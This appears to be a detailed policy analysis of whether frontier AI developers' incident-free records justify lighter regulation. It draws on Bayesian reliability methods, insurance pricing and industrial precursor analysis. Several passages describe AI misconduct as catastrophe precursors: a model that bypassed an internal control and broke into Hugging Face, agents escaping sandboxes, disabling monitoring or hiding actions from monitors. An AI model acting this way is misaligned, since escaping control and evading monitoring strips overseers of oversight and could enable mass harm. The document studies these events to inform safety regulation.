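Here five clean years cut the worst-case risk by at least two-thirds, a much larger effect than the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.05 would suggest. This is partly because the worst case with no record is a fault certain to cause a catastrophe within five years, and five clean years rule that out. Someone who already expected a fault to take a century to cause harm would learn much less. The remaining risk also depends heavily on the prior. The assessor has to start out 98% sure that there is no fault to get the risk down to 0.5% over five years, or about one in 1,000 a year.

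Zhao and colleagues use a related version of the method for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a car needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. If the manufacturer was aiming for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that it succeeded needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million, more than the rule of three requires without prior beliefs.

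By the same rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that developers' catastrophe rate is below 1% a year takes 300 clean developer-years. For an assessor who is already 90% sure that the rate is below 0.01%, it takes about 75, still three times the 24 that six developers accumulate in four years. Even then, most of the assurance comes from the prior. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the clean years only have to roughly double the odds.

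The case for relief therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's manufacturer could base it on a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learned software, that only brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods. They could then count how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two other possible sources. The organisation may have used the same process to build a series of similar products that proved fault-free, or experience may show that its checks catch nearly all faults.

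AI developers would struggle to supply any of these. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can yet prove that the design of machine-learned software is correct. A developer could instead rely on a simple control outside the model, such as blocking its internet access, but the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had first bypassed a control of that kind. A run of safe products is also weaker evidence than it seems. Under Littlewood and Strigini's ignorance prior, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding on the next attempt. Five safe models out of five would give 86%, assuming that the next model is similar and that the first five really were safe rather than lucky. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, even for conventional software.

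A single failure caused by a design fault also defeats an argument that a system is fault-free. The probability that it is fault-free drops to zero, and the assessor has to start again. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because when a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

Pessimistic assumptions can also lead a regulator to be reassured too quickly. Suppose a regulator assumes that any unsafe developer would cause a catastrophe almost every year. After two or three years without one, the regulator would conclude that the developer is almost certainly safe. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular question and a particular set of observations. It also reports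 earlier findings that even small departures from independence between trials can change the results considerably.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some catastrophes could never appear in anyone's record, because they would kill everyone who might have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that history therefore makes such events look rarer than they are. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Only 9% of the possible histories in which humanity survives include an eruption, so survivors who took that figure as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues say that historical estimates deserve no confidence for an event that nobody could survive. If that is right, the fact that AI has not yet caused human extinction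 is no evidence that it won't.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence, because people are more likely to be around after a long period if deadly events are rare. In his view, this exactly offsets the bias, so a long record is as good a guide to the risk as a long series of coin flips is to a coin's chance of landing heads. He argues that a surviving human should reach the same estimate as a Martian watching the Earth, who would be there to see humanity die out and so has no anthropic shadow to correct for. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also finds the simple historical estimate probably acceptable, though more tentatively. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, but his conclusion requires a long record, and frontier AI has existed for only a few years. The dispute also matters only for extinction, since a catastrophe of the size defined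 in SB 53 would leave plenty of witnesses. Estimates for those smaller catastrophes could still suffer from ordinary survivorship bias. If a catastrophe bankrupts the company that caused it, every developer still in business may have a clean record, so a regulator estimating the industry's catastrophe rate has to count the companies that closed.

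## Heavy-tailed losses and insurance premiums

The calculations so far covered how often a developer might cause a catastrophe. To set a premium, an insurer also has to estimate what a catastrophe would cost, since the expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average cost. A developer with no catastrophe on its record may still have smaller losses that an insurer can study, such as those from outages and lawsuits. But if a few enormous losses make up most of the total, the average of the small ones is much lower than the true average.

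### When a few losses make up most of the total

A distribution of losses with this property has a heavy tail. The usual example is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^τ,

where τ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. At an index of 1.1, losses between $1 billion and $2 billion cost almost as much in total as losses between $500 million and $1 billion, because they are twice as large and only slightly less than half as common.

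If the index τ is above 1, the average loss is mτ/(τ − 1), and the largest fraction p of losses makes up p^(1 − 1/τ) of the total. If τ is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite and no premium would be enough.

Suppose a developer's smallest loss is $1 million and the index is 1.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. Half of its losses will be below $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million. The largest 1% of losses each exceed $66 million and together make up about 66% of the total. Under a thin-tailed exponential distribution starting at zero, the largest 1% would make up less than 6%.

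About 90% of developers with ten losses each (0.99^10) would have none from the largest 1% of losses, which account for most of the fair premium. Their recorded losses would average about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true average.

Nor does the typical loss reveal how heavy the tail is. The table keeps the smallest loss at $1 million.

| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | Share of the total from the largest 1% |
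|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million | 80% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 66% |
| 1.2 | $1.8 million | $6 million | 46% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 22% |
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 10% |

An insurer could try to estimate the index from the developer's losses. The standard error of the usual estimate is about τ/√n for n losses, or 0.35 for ten losses when the index τ is 1.1. Even with a thousand losses, any index between about 1.03 and 1.17 would be plausible, so the average loss could be anywhere from $7 million to more than $30 million.

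### Credibility when the variance is infinite

A Pareto distribution has infinite variance when its index is 2 or less. If the variance within firms is infinite, so is k in Bühlmann's formula, and the formula gives no weight to a firm's own average loss, however long its record.

The weight shrinks well before the index reaches 2. Zhao and Poudyal derive the formula for Pareto losses whose scale varies between firms according to a gamma distribution with shape s:

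Z = n / (n + (s + 1)τ/(τ − 2)).

They use a shape of 4 in their simulations. With that shape, ten losses get a weight of 40% when the index is 3, 9% when it is 2.1 and 1% when it is 2.01. Ten losses from an exponential distribution would get 67%.

No real loss is unlimited, so the true variance must be finite, but it can still be so large that a firm's own record gets almost no weight. If losses have a tail index of 1.1 and cannot exceed $10 trillion, and firms' true averages differ by about as much as the overall average, k is on the order of 100,000 losses. A record of ten losses would then get a weight of about 0.0001.

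This result concerns only the average cost per incident. An insurer can still use a developer's incident count to estimate how often more incidents will occur, but it needs another source for their average cost.

Actuaries can also keep the firm's own average but limit the influence of the largest losses. A trimmed average discards them, while a winsorized average lowers them to a chosen percentile. Both make the variance finite, so Z is again above zero.

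Zhao and Poudyal tested both methods on simulated claims. In one simulation, they drew 94% of losses from a well-behaved distribution and 6% from one with a tail index of about 2.2. The ordinary method estimated the variance within firms at almost 15 times the variance of the well-behaved losses. Winsorizing the largest 1% of losses reduced the overestimate to 21%, and winsorizing the largest 5% reduced it to 1%. When they raised the share of heavy-tailed losses to 10%, the ordinary method overestimated the variance by only 76%, presumably because that run happened to contain fewer enormous losses.

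This stability comes with an underestimate of the average loss. When 6% of losses were heavy-tailed, Zhao and Poudyal's estimate was 4% below the true average if they winsorized the largest 5% of losses, and 9% below it if they trimmed them. An insurer might accept that, particularly if the extreme values are data errors or flukes.

The error is much larger at an index of 1.1. Winsorizing the largest 1% of losses lowers the average from $11 million to $4.4 million, so a premium based on the lower average would omit 60% of the expected loss. The omitted part comes entirely from the largest losses, which are the main reason for regulating frontier developers. A developer could therefore get a stable, statistically defensible discount that does not reflect the harm its regulator most wants to prevent.

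### Pricing in layers

An insurer that caps losses when judging a firm's record has to charge for the amount above the cap in some other way. It can divide its cover into layers, each paying for the part of a loss between two amounts. In the example above, the average loss of $11 million consists of about $2.5 million from the first $5 million of each loss, $2.2 million from the part between $5 million and $100 million, and $6.3 million from the part above $100 million. The insurer can use a firm's own record to help price the bottom layer, but for the top layer it needs pooled data from many firms, or a model of how a catastrophe could happen and what it would cost.

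Such models are expensive and uncertain. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers mostly build them where losses could be severe and past data are a poor guide, as with natural disasters, terrorism and nuclear power. He collects estimates of the cost of a catastrophic cyberattack and suggests that they may differ by up to a factor of ten even after allowing for their different definitions.

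McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* describes the problem nuclear insurers faced when they wrote a simple layered plan in the early 1970s. Since 1959, the American pools insuring damage to nuclear plants had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses. Their largest loss was about $3.5 million, but many of their policies had combined limits of $100 million, so one accident could cost more than twice all the premiums they had earned. The insurers opposed any reduction in rates, "in spite of the good record".

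A committee of five actuaries split the expected losses into two equal parts. "Normal" losses were the first $5 million of every loss, and the plan gave ten years of them full credibility. "Excess" losses were everything above $5 million. For these the plan used up to 20 years of experience, with a credibility factor of

Z = P/(P + $500 million),

where P is the total premium the pools had earned over the period. With $48 million of premium, Z was 10% after rounding. The actuaries chose the $500 million because they expected the pools to have earned about that much by 1982, and they wanted a substantial amount of premium behind them before Z reached 50%. They also set the equal split by judgment. Data on large fires suggested that excess losses deserved less than half, but the engineers and underwriters thought radioactive contamination made a catastrophe much more likely.

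The discount for 1972 was 7.7%. McClure calculated that it would grow to more than 30% by 1979 if no loss exceeded $5 million and normal losses stayed low. A single $50 million loss in 1972 would have turned the discount into a 6% surcharge. Yet $12 million of losses, none above $5 million, would have produced a 12.7% surcharge, because they would have counted in full. The actuaries evidently regarded a run of small losses as better evidence about future costs than one large loss.

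This plan gave no plant a discount for its own record. It applied the same adjustment to every policy because the actuaries thought that rating plants individually would either make premiums swing wildly or require a formula that hardly responded to experience. Even the industry's combined record had limited influence on rates for the catastrophe layer. At the maximum credibility of 50%, two decades without an excess loss at any plant would have cut those rates by 25%.

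### How nuclear insurers reward good operators

Insurance for harm to the public works differently from insurance for the plant itself. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry public liability insurance and limits their total liability for an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must have $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together provide more than $16 billion.

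A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells the private cover. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Commission to send to Congress, explains that ANI cannot price this cover actuarially because there are few reactors and no significant history of losses. Its underwriters therefore rely on judgment. A reactor's size and location usually affect its premium most, but the underwriters also compare its operating history, including radiation releases, regulatory compliance and abnormal events, with that of all other insured reactors and add a credit or charge.

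A good operator can therefore pay less, but the reduction is based on a broader record than years without a catastrophe. ANI also inspects the plants. Trout, drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that these inspections produce an "engineering rating factor" that can add a surcharge to the premium. The factor correlates with the Commission's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Inspectors can update such a rating whenever they visit, whereas a plant's catastrophe record might not change for decades.

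ANI gives discounts for low past claims through a separate, industry-wide refund plan. It puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve for ten years, then returns part of it depending on the industry's claims. In 2018 it returned just over $53 million, or about 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. For premiums paid in 1989, the refund was only 21.5%. An operator with no claims still gets a smaller refund if other operators have had expensive ones.

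The ten-year delay lets ANI see more claims before it gives money back, which matters because radiation injuries can take a long time to appear. Arceneaux and colleagues mention recent claims over exposures as far back as the 1960s. A clean record at the end of a policy year may mean only that nobody has claimed yet. Trout makes a similar point about asbestos, where claims emerged decades after exposure, and concludes that a firm's own claims history is of limited use in pricing such risks. AI developers could face the same problem if, for example, stolen model weights enabled an attack years after the theft.

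An operator's safety record doesn't affect what it pays for the shared layer above its private cover. Before an accident, ANI charges a flat fee per reactor, which was $30,000 in 2019. After an accident, the maximum contribution is the same for every reactor, however well run. Operators pay it in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). This arrangement gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other plants, but it doesn't offer safer operators a discount.

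The nuclear case does support one claim by advocates of insuring AI, that insurers can sometimes price a catastrophe sensibly without having seen many. Trout describes a 1981 study that used premiums to work out how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core. It arrived at about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a leading government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, even though the industry's record was still short when they set the premiums.

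### Proposals to insure frontier developers

Trout argues that insurance could make frontier developers safer. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the AI insurance market, though he states that it did not fund the research. He starts from the familiar objection that a company has less reason to be careful if it can pass its losses to an insurer, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect developers, fund safety research, set conditions on cover and vary premiums with risk.

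Trout expects this to happen mainly for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Customers can punish a company for frequent product failures by leaving, so insurance adds less there. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Trout also finds that insurers prevent losses better when they specialise in one industry or when the policyholders own the insurer (a mutual).

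Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical, and draw on cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Trout cites their work when noting that an insurer can cut the cost of claims by helping clients avoid legal blame, without making anyone safer. He considers this the most serious way for regulation by insurance to fail. He thinks strict liability would help because a developer would have to pay for the harm it caused even if it had not been careless.

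Trout is more positive about cyber insurers' pricing. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic. But he accepts, citing Schwarcz and Wolff, that these totals show little about whether insurers charge each client the right price. Insurers would need to do that to set a discount for one developer's clean record. Cyber insurers have also protected their profits by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes, so their success is weak evidence that they could price an AI catastrophe.

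Existing insurance policies leave out much of the risk from AI. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They cover many smaller AI losses only because their general wording doesn't exclude them, and insurers have begun to add exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers explicitly cover AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, but exclude for now the risks that could hit many policyholders at once, such as a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could lead thousands of businesses to file claims.

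The report, whose many contributors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies, also casts doubt on the value of past claims. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited cover and expanding it as claims data arrive. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so any model based on past claims will lag behind. They propose using performance test scores instead of claims data, so that a developer with a short record could still earn a lower premium by testing well.

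For the largest risks, Trout's 2025 paper proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance against specified catastrophes, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failure, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Insurers commonly aim to pay out around half of their premiums, so a price of 6–10% would correspond to losing the full limit once every 20 to 33 years, although much of the price would reflect uncertainty rather than a firm estimate. Evidence about a developer's safeguards might reduce that uncertainty, but five years without a catastrophe would do little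 to reduce it, given the likelihood ratios already calculated.

Trout expects insurers would probably not offer cover above about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten the insurance industry with a compulsory pool if they don't. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's catastrophes, so they would have a reason to demand proof of safety before granting anyone a discount. However, a mutual with only a handful of members might struggle to pay for even one very large loss.

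Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors in these bonds receive interest, but if a defined disaster occurs, some or all of their capital goes to whoever arranged the cover. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already used such bonds for earthquake insurance. Because investors put up the money in advance, it would still be available if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer. Investors would also put a price on the risk, and a developer could point to a falling price as independent support for lighter regulation. But while investors can use long records of earthquakes to price earthquake bonds, for AI they would rely heavily on models that nobody has tested against an actual catastrophe.

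Insurers can also miss a danger completely. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Many failed to foresee how much lost business they would have to cover during the 2020 lockdowns, although life insurers, which had modelled pandemics for years, coped fairly well. Trout concludes that insurers are reasonably good at pricing dangers they have thought about but can be ruinously wrong about the others. A low premium for a developer might therefore mean that its insurer has examined the worst scenarios and found them unlikely, or that it has never considered them.

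### Losses that no premium covers

Even a perfectly informed insurer would charge only for the losses it might have to pay. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might cause. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion would lose the same amount in a $500 billion disaster as in a $50 billion one, so liability gives it no additional financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance can help if it covers more than the developer could pay, because the insurer then has a reason to demand greater care.

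Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. The largest technology companies could pay that much themselves. In 2025 he thought smaller developers might not be able to, although some of their revenues were growing fast. The largest developers are therefore not judgment-proof for a catastrophe at California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, but they might be for damage in the trillions. Much of a developer's value also lies in its staff, reputation and future sales, which might disappear in the catastrophe that produced the claims.

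A heavy tail makes the uncovered share of the expected loss large. In the earlier example, with losses of at least $1 million and an index of 1.1, a policy limit of $2 billion leaves about 43% of the expected loss uncovered. A $20 billion limit still leaves 34%. The insurer has no reason to study how likely losses above the limit are, or how much worse they could get, because it would pay the same amount.

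Suppose a developer's good record earns it a third off the premium for a $2 billion policy. The discount may be fair for the losses the policy covers, but it does not show that the developer is safer overall. Two developers could pay the same premium even if one was far more likely to cause a trillion-dollar disaster, as long as the other's higher chance of smaller losses made up the difference. A regulator would therefore need a separate estimate of losses above $2 billion before using the premium to decide how often to audit.

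The nuclear industry has the same gap. ANI offered at most $60 million of cover in 1957, or more than $500 million in 2019 money, so its 2017 limit of $450 million was no higher in real terms. If damages exceed the private and shared layers of insurance combined, Congress has to decide whether to pay more, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from.

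Some proposals would make developers pay for this uncovered risk in advance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would let courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that is correlated with an uninsurable one. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such harms may be hard to identify and that courts would estimate the correlation badly. He proposes that the government insure developers against uninsurable disasters and charge a compulsory fee for each large training run. The United States once charged nuclear operators for government cover, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely.

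Trout would base the AI fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, to stop developers from understating their own risk. A clean record could lower the fee only by changing the experts' estimates of the risk. The government could not pay compensation after human extinction either, and Trout accepts that for this risk the fee would work as a tax on dangerous activity rather than as insurance.

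## Whether small incidents predict large ones

Regulators have almost no AI catastrophes to learn from, but they could count precursors, which are smaller, more frequent events that share part of the causal path to a catastrophe. For example, an AI agent that escapes its developer's restricted environment has completed a step that a disastrous attack might also need, even if the agent then does nothing harmful. A developer might have several such escapes a year, which is enough to make its record informative.

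### From precursors to catastrophes

If a catastrophe can happen only after a particular precursor, then

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × q,

where q is the probability that all the remaining barriers fail once the precursor has happened. Suppose a developer's agents escape four times a year, and one escape in 1,000 would get past everything else, such as the developer's monitoring, the staff who can shut the agent down and the security of other companies' systems. The developer's catastrophe rate is then 0.4% a year. If catastrophes can happen in several separate ways, their rates add up.

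The precursor rate is fairly easy to measure. If escapes are independent, 20 in five years give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 6.2 a year. A record of only five escapes in five years is about 3,200 times as likely if the true rate is one a year as if it is four. If q, the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe, is 1 in 1,000, those two escape rates imply catastrophe rates of 0.1% and 0.4% a year. Five years without a catastrophe would be only 1.015 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

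But the record contains almost no information about q, the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, 20 escapes without a catastrophe put an upper bound of 15% on q. Multiplying that by four escapes a year gives 60% a year, the same bound that five clean years gave without any precursor data. More escapes in those five years would lower the bound on q but raise the escape rate by the same factor, so the result would still be 60%. If experts' estimates of q range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe rate could be anywhere from 4% to 0.04% a year, however carefully the developer counts its escapes.

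If q differs between developers, the one with fewer escapes can have the higher catastrophe rate. A developer with one escape a year and a q of 1 in 100 has a catastrophe rate of 1% a year, more than double that of the developer with four escapes. A regulator therefore needs separate evidence about each developer's barriers.

### Accidents in mines and on building sites

The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In 1931 he estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle. Many concluded that preventing the small accidents at the bottom would proportionally reduce the serious ones at the top.

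Manuele (2011) argues in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich's ratio has no sound basis. Nobody has been able to find Heinrich's data, and his description of it changed over the years. In his first edition, the 330 accidents all had the same cause, but by the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. Manuele points out that the later description would give a worker who falls from the tenth floor a 10-in-11 chance of escaping unhurt. Heinrich also counted any injury reported to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner as "major", so few of the major injuries were disasters.

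Later insurance data fit the theory poorly, because small and serious claims both fell but not in proportion. Between 1999 and 2003, the percentage drop in American workers' compensation claims below $2,000 was about five times the drop in claims above $50,000.

A triangle would appear in accident figures even if small and large accidents had unrelated causes, because minor harm is more common. A better test is whether workplaces with more small accidents go on to have more deaths. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) tested this with data on 27,466 American mines and 668 fatal events from 2000 to 2012. Each additional injury that needed medical treatment but no time off raised a mine's odds of a fatal event the next year by 19%. However, mines with more working hours have more accidents of every kind, and adjusting for hours shrank the effect to about 1%, which was statistically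 indistinguishable from zero. Each permanently disabling injury still raised the odds by 37%, and each near miss by 2%.

The near misses in this study were serious events. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) explains that mines must report certain accidents even when nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. All could easily kill someone, which may be why they helped predict deaths when ordinary injuries did not. Ordinary injuries had quite different causes from deaths.

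| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | Not in the top ten |
| Slip or fall | 10% | 25% | Not in the top ten |
| Dust explosion | 9% | Not in the top ten | 4% |
| Roof fall | 9% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling material | Not in the top ten | 34% | Not in the top ten |

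A mine could prevent most of its lifting injuries without making a dust explosion any less likely. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents involving a high-energy source, such as a vehicle or an electrical contact, may predict severe ones.

Moore and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for hours, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal event the next year compared with mines that lost none. But mines that lost between 1 and 16 days did no worse than mines that lost none. This weakens the case for granting relief for a spotless record, because a regulator that favoured mines with no lost days over mines with a few would have been rewarding a difference with no detectable connection to deaths.

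The study doesn't show whether small accidents predict disasters with many victims. It counted every fatal accident as one event, even the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) are more pessimistic about injury rates in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*. They examined 15 years of data from ten construction companies and found no association between deaths and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the standard American measure of workplace injuries. Ten companies may have had too few deaths to reveal a weak connection, but the result is consistent with the small effect of ordinary injuries in mines. Changes in the rate were also 96–98% random, and it took more than 100 months of data for past rates to be useful in predicting future ones. In one example, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has nearly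 twice the injury rate of one with 24 in 6 million hours, but chance alone could explain the difference.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

A company can underestimate its risk of catastrophe if it judges that risk by its injury rate. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. A panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its American refineries for a sign of acceptable process safety.

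Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips and falls, while process safety means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment. Measures that reduce falls, such as better boots, do not stop a tower from overflowing, which is how the Texas City refinery disaster began. The refinery did have relevant precursors. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the vent system involved in the disaster had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004.

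The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also had a good injury record. When a blowout killed 11 people in April 2010, the rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. Managers were on board at the time, partly to praise the crew for that record. The rig's owner, Transocean, later called 2010 its best year for safety by its own statistical measures and paid its executives safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

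Transocean also had a more relevant warning. In December 2009, oil and gas entered a well beneath another of its rigs, in the North Sea, after a key barrier passed a test and then failed. That crew closed the well in time. The incident resembled the Deepwater Horizon blowout much more closely than minor injuries did, but it would hardly have affected an injury rate. BP's own investigation, which Manuele quotes, found that the disaster resulted from a linked series of mechanical failures, human judgments and design choices. Multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates could therefore have understated the risk of a blowout, because that calculation assumes the barriers fail independently.

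### How nuclear regulators weigh precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a better approach by estimating how close each event came to disaster. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into a model of possible accidents and calculate the probability that further failures would have severely damaged the reactor core (NRC 1999). This conditional core damage probability corresponds to q. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million.

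*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how selective the process is. In 2024, American plants submitted 165 event reports. Analysts studied 24 of them closely and classified nine as precursors. One was a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that shut down a reactor and started its emergency generators. Analysts estimated that it had a 4-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. They identified a tenth precursor, the failure of an emergency generator at the Waterford plant, from an inspection finding. The plant had issued no event report for it.

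Over ten years the programme identified 74 precursors, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the others, so a simple count of precursors would be a poor guide to the total risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, of which only 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold and 26 exceeded one in 1,000.

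These probabilities are only as accurate as the risk model used to calculate them. Plants test their emergency generators regularly, so analysts have data on how often generators fail. AI developers could similarly measure how often a model evades their monitoring when they instruct it to try. This would give a useful estimate of one part of q, provided the test resembled a real escape and the model used its full capabilities.

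Even in the nuclear industry, the programme has focused primarily on the risk from all plants together rather than from individual ones, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). South Texas shows why it is hard to judge one plant by its count. At the end of 2023, the plant would have looked like an excellent candidate for regulatory relief, because the programme had identified only one precursor there, in 1993. The programme then identified three in 2024.

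The NRC adjusts its oversight of individual plants through a separate system that combines performance indicators with inspection findings. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025. Those 90 avoid extra scrutiny, but each still faces thousands of hours of baseline inspection.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had good ratings under this system when workers found a large cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel in March 2002. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The NRC later estimated that this and other defects had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, or 6,000 times the threshold for a precursor.

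The performance indicators mostly measured events such as unplanned shutdowns, and corrosion causes no such event until something breaks. Rust particles kept clogging air filters near the reactor, among other warnings, but the plant continued to operate.

### Near misses as reassurance

People can get used to warnings when nothing bad follows. In one of their experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a spacecraft project who had made questionable decisions. In different versions of the story, the mission succeeded, failed, or succeeded only because luck prevented a flaw from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another of the experiments, participants operating a simulated Mars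 rover took more risk if they knew about earlier near misses.

This reaction is partly rational, because a near miss is some evidence that the barriers work. Suppose a regulator expects 0.2 precursors a year, with a gamma prior of shape 1 and a prior weight of five years. It thinks q, the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe, is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. It therefore estimates the catastrophe rate at 3.1% a year. After a year with one near miss, its estimate of q falls from 15.5% to 13%, but its estimate of the precursor rate rises to 0.33 a year. The estimated catastrophe rate rises to 4.3%. A year without any precursor would have lowered it to 2.6%. A near miss would be mildly reassuring only if the regulator already knew the precursor rate well.

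In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley also found that near misses made people more cautious when the description emphasised how close they came to disaster. A regulator could therefore require developers to state which barriers failed, which held and how much luck was involved.

### Possible precursors of an AI catastrophe

Several kinds of AI incident plausibly share a causal path with a catastrophe, and OpenAI has already disclosed incidents of some of these kinds.

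| Event | Catastrophe it could lead to | What would still have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains access that nobody gave it | Major cyberattack or loss of control | Monitoring misses it, staff fail to stop it, and the systems it reaches are poorly defended |
| An agent disables monitoring | Loss of control | Other checks fail while the agent does something dangerous |
| A safeguard fails and a model helps someone build a weapon | Biological or chemical attack | The user has the skill and materials, and nobody intervenes |
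| Someone steals credentials for a developer's systems | Misuse of stolen model weights | Other security fails, and the thief can use the weights to cause mass harm |

How far an incident progressed matters as much as its type. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face first got around an internal control, so at least two barriers failed. Counting incidents would give that one the same weight as an escape the developer stopped immediately.

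Similar-looking incidents can also have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes into system factors (such as development choices), contextual factors (such as the tools an agent can use), and the agent's cognitive errors. An agent that deletes a database because it misread an instruction has little in common with one that hides its actions from a monitor. A developer could greatly reduce mistakes like the first agent's, much as BP reduced minor injuries, without making a catastrophe less likely.

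Most of the remaining barriers to a biological attack are outside the developer's control. The developer may know how often its safeguards fail, but not how many of the users who got past them had the skill and intention to make a weapon.

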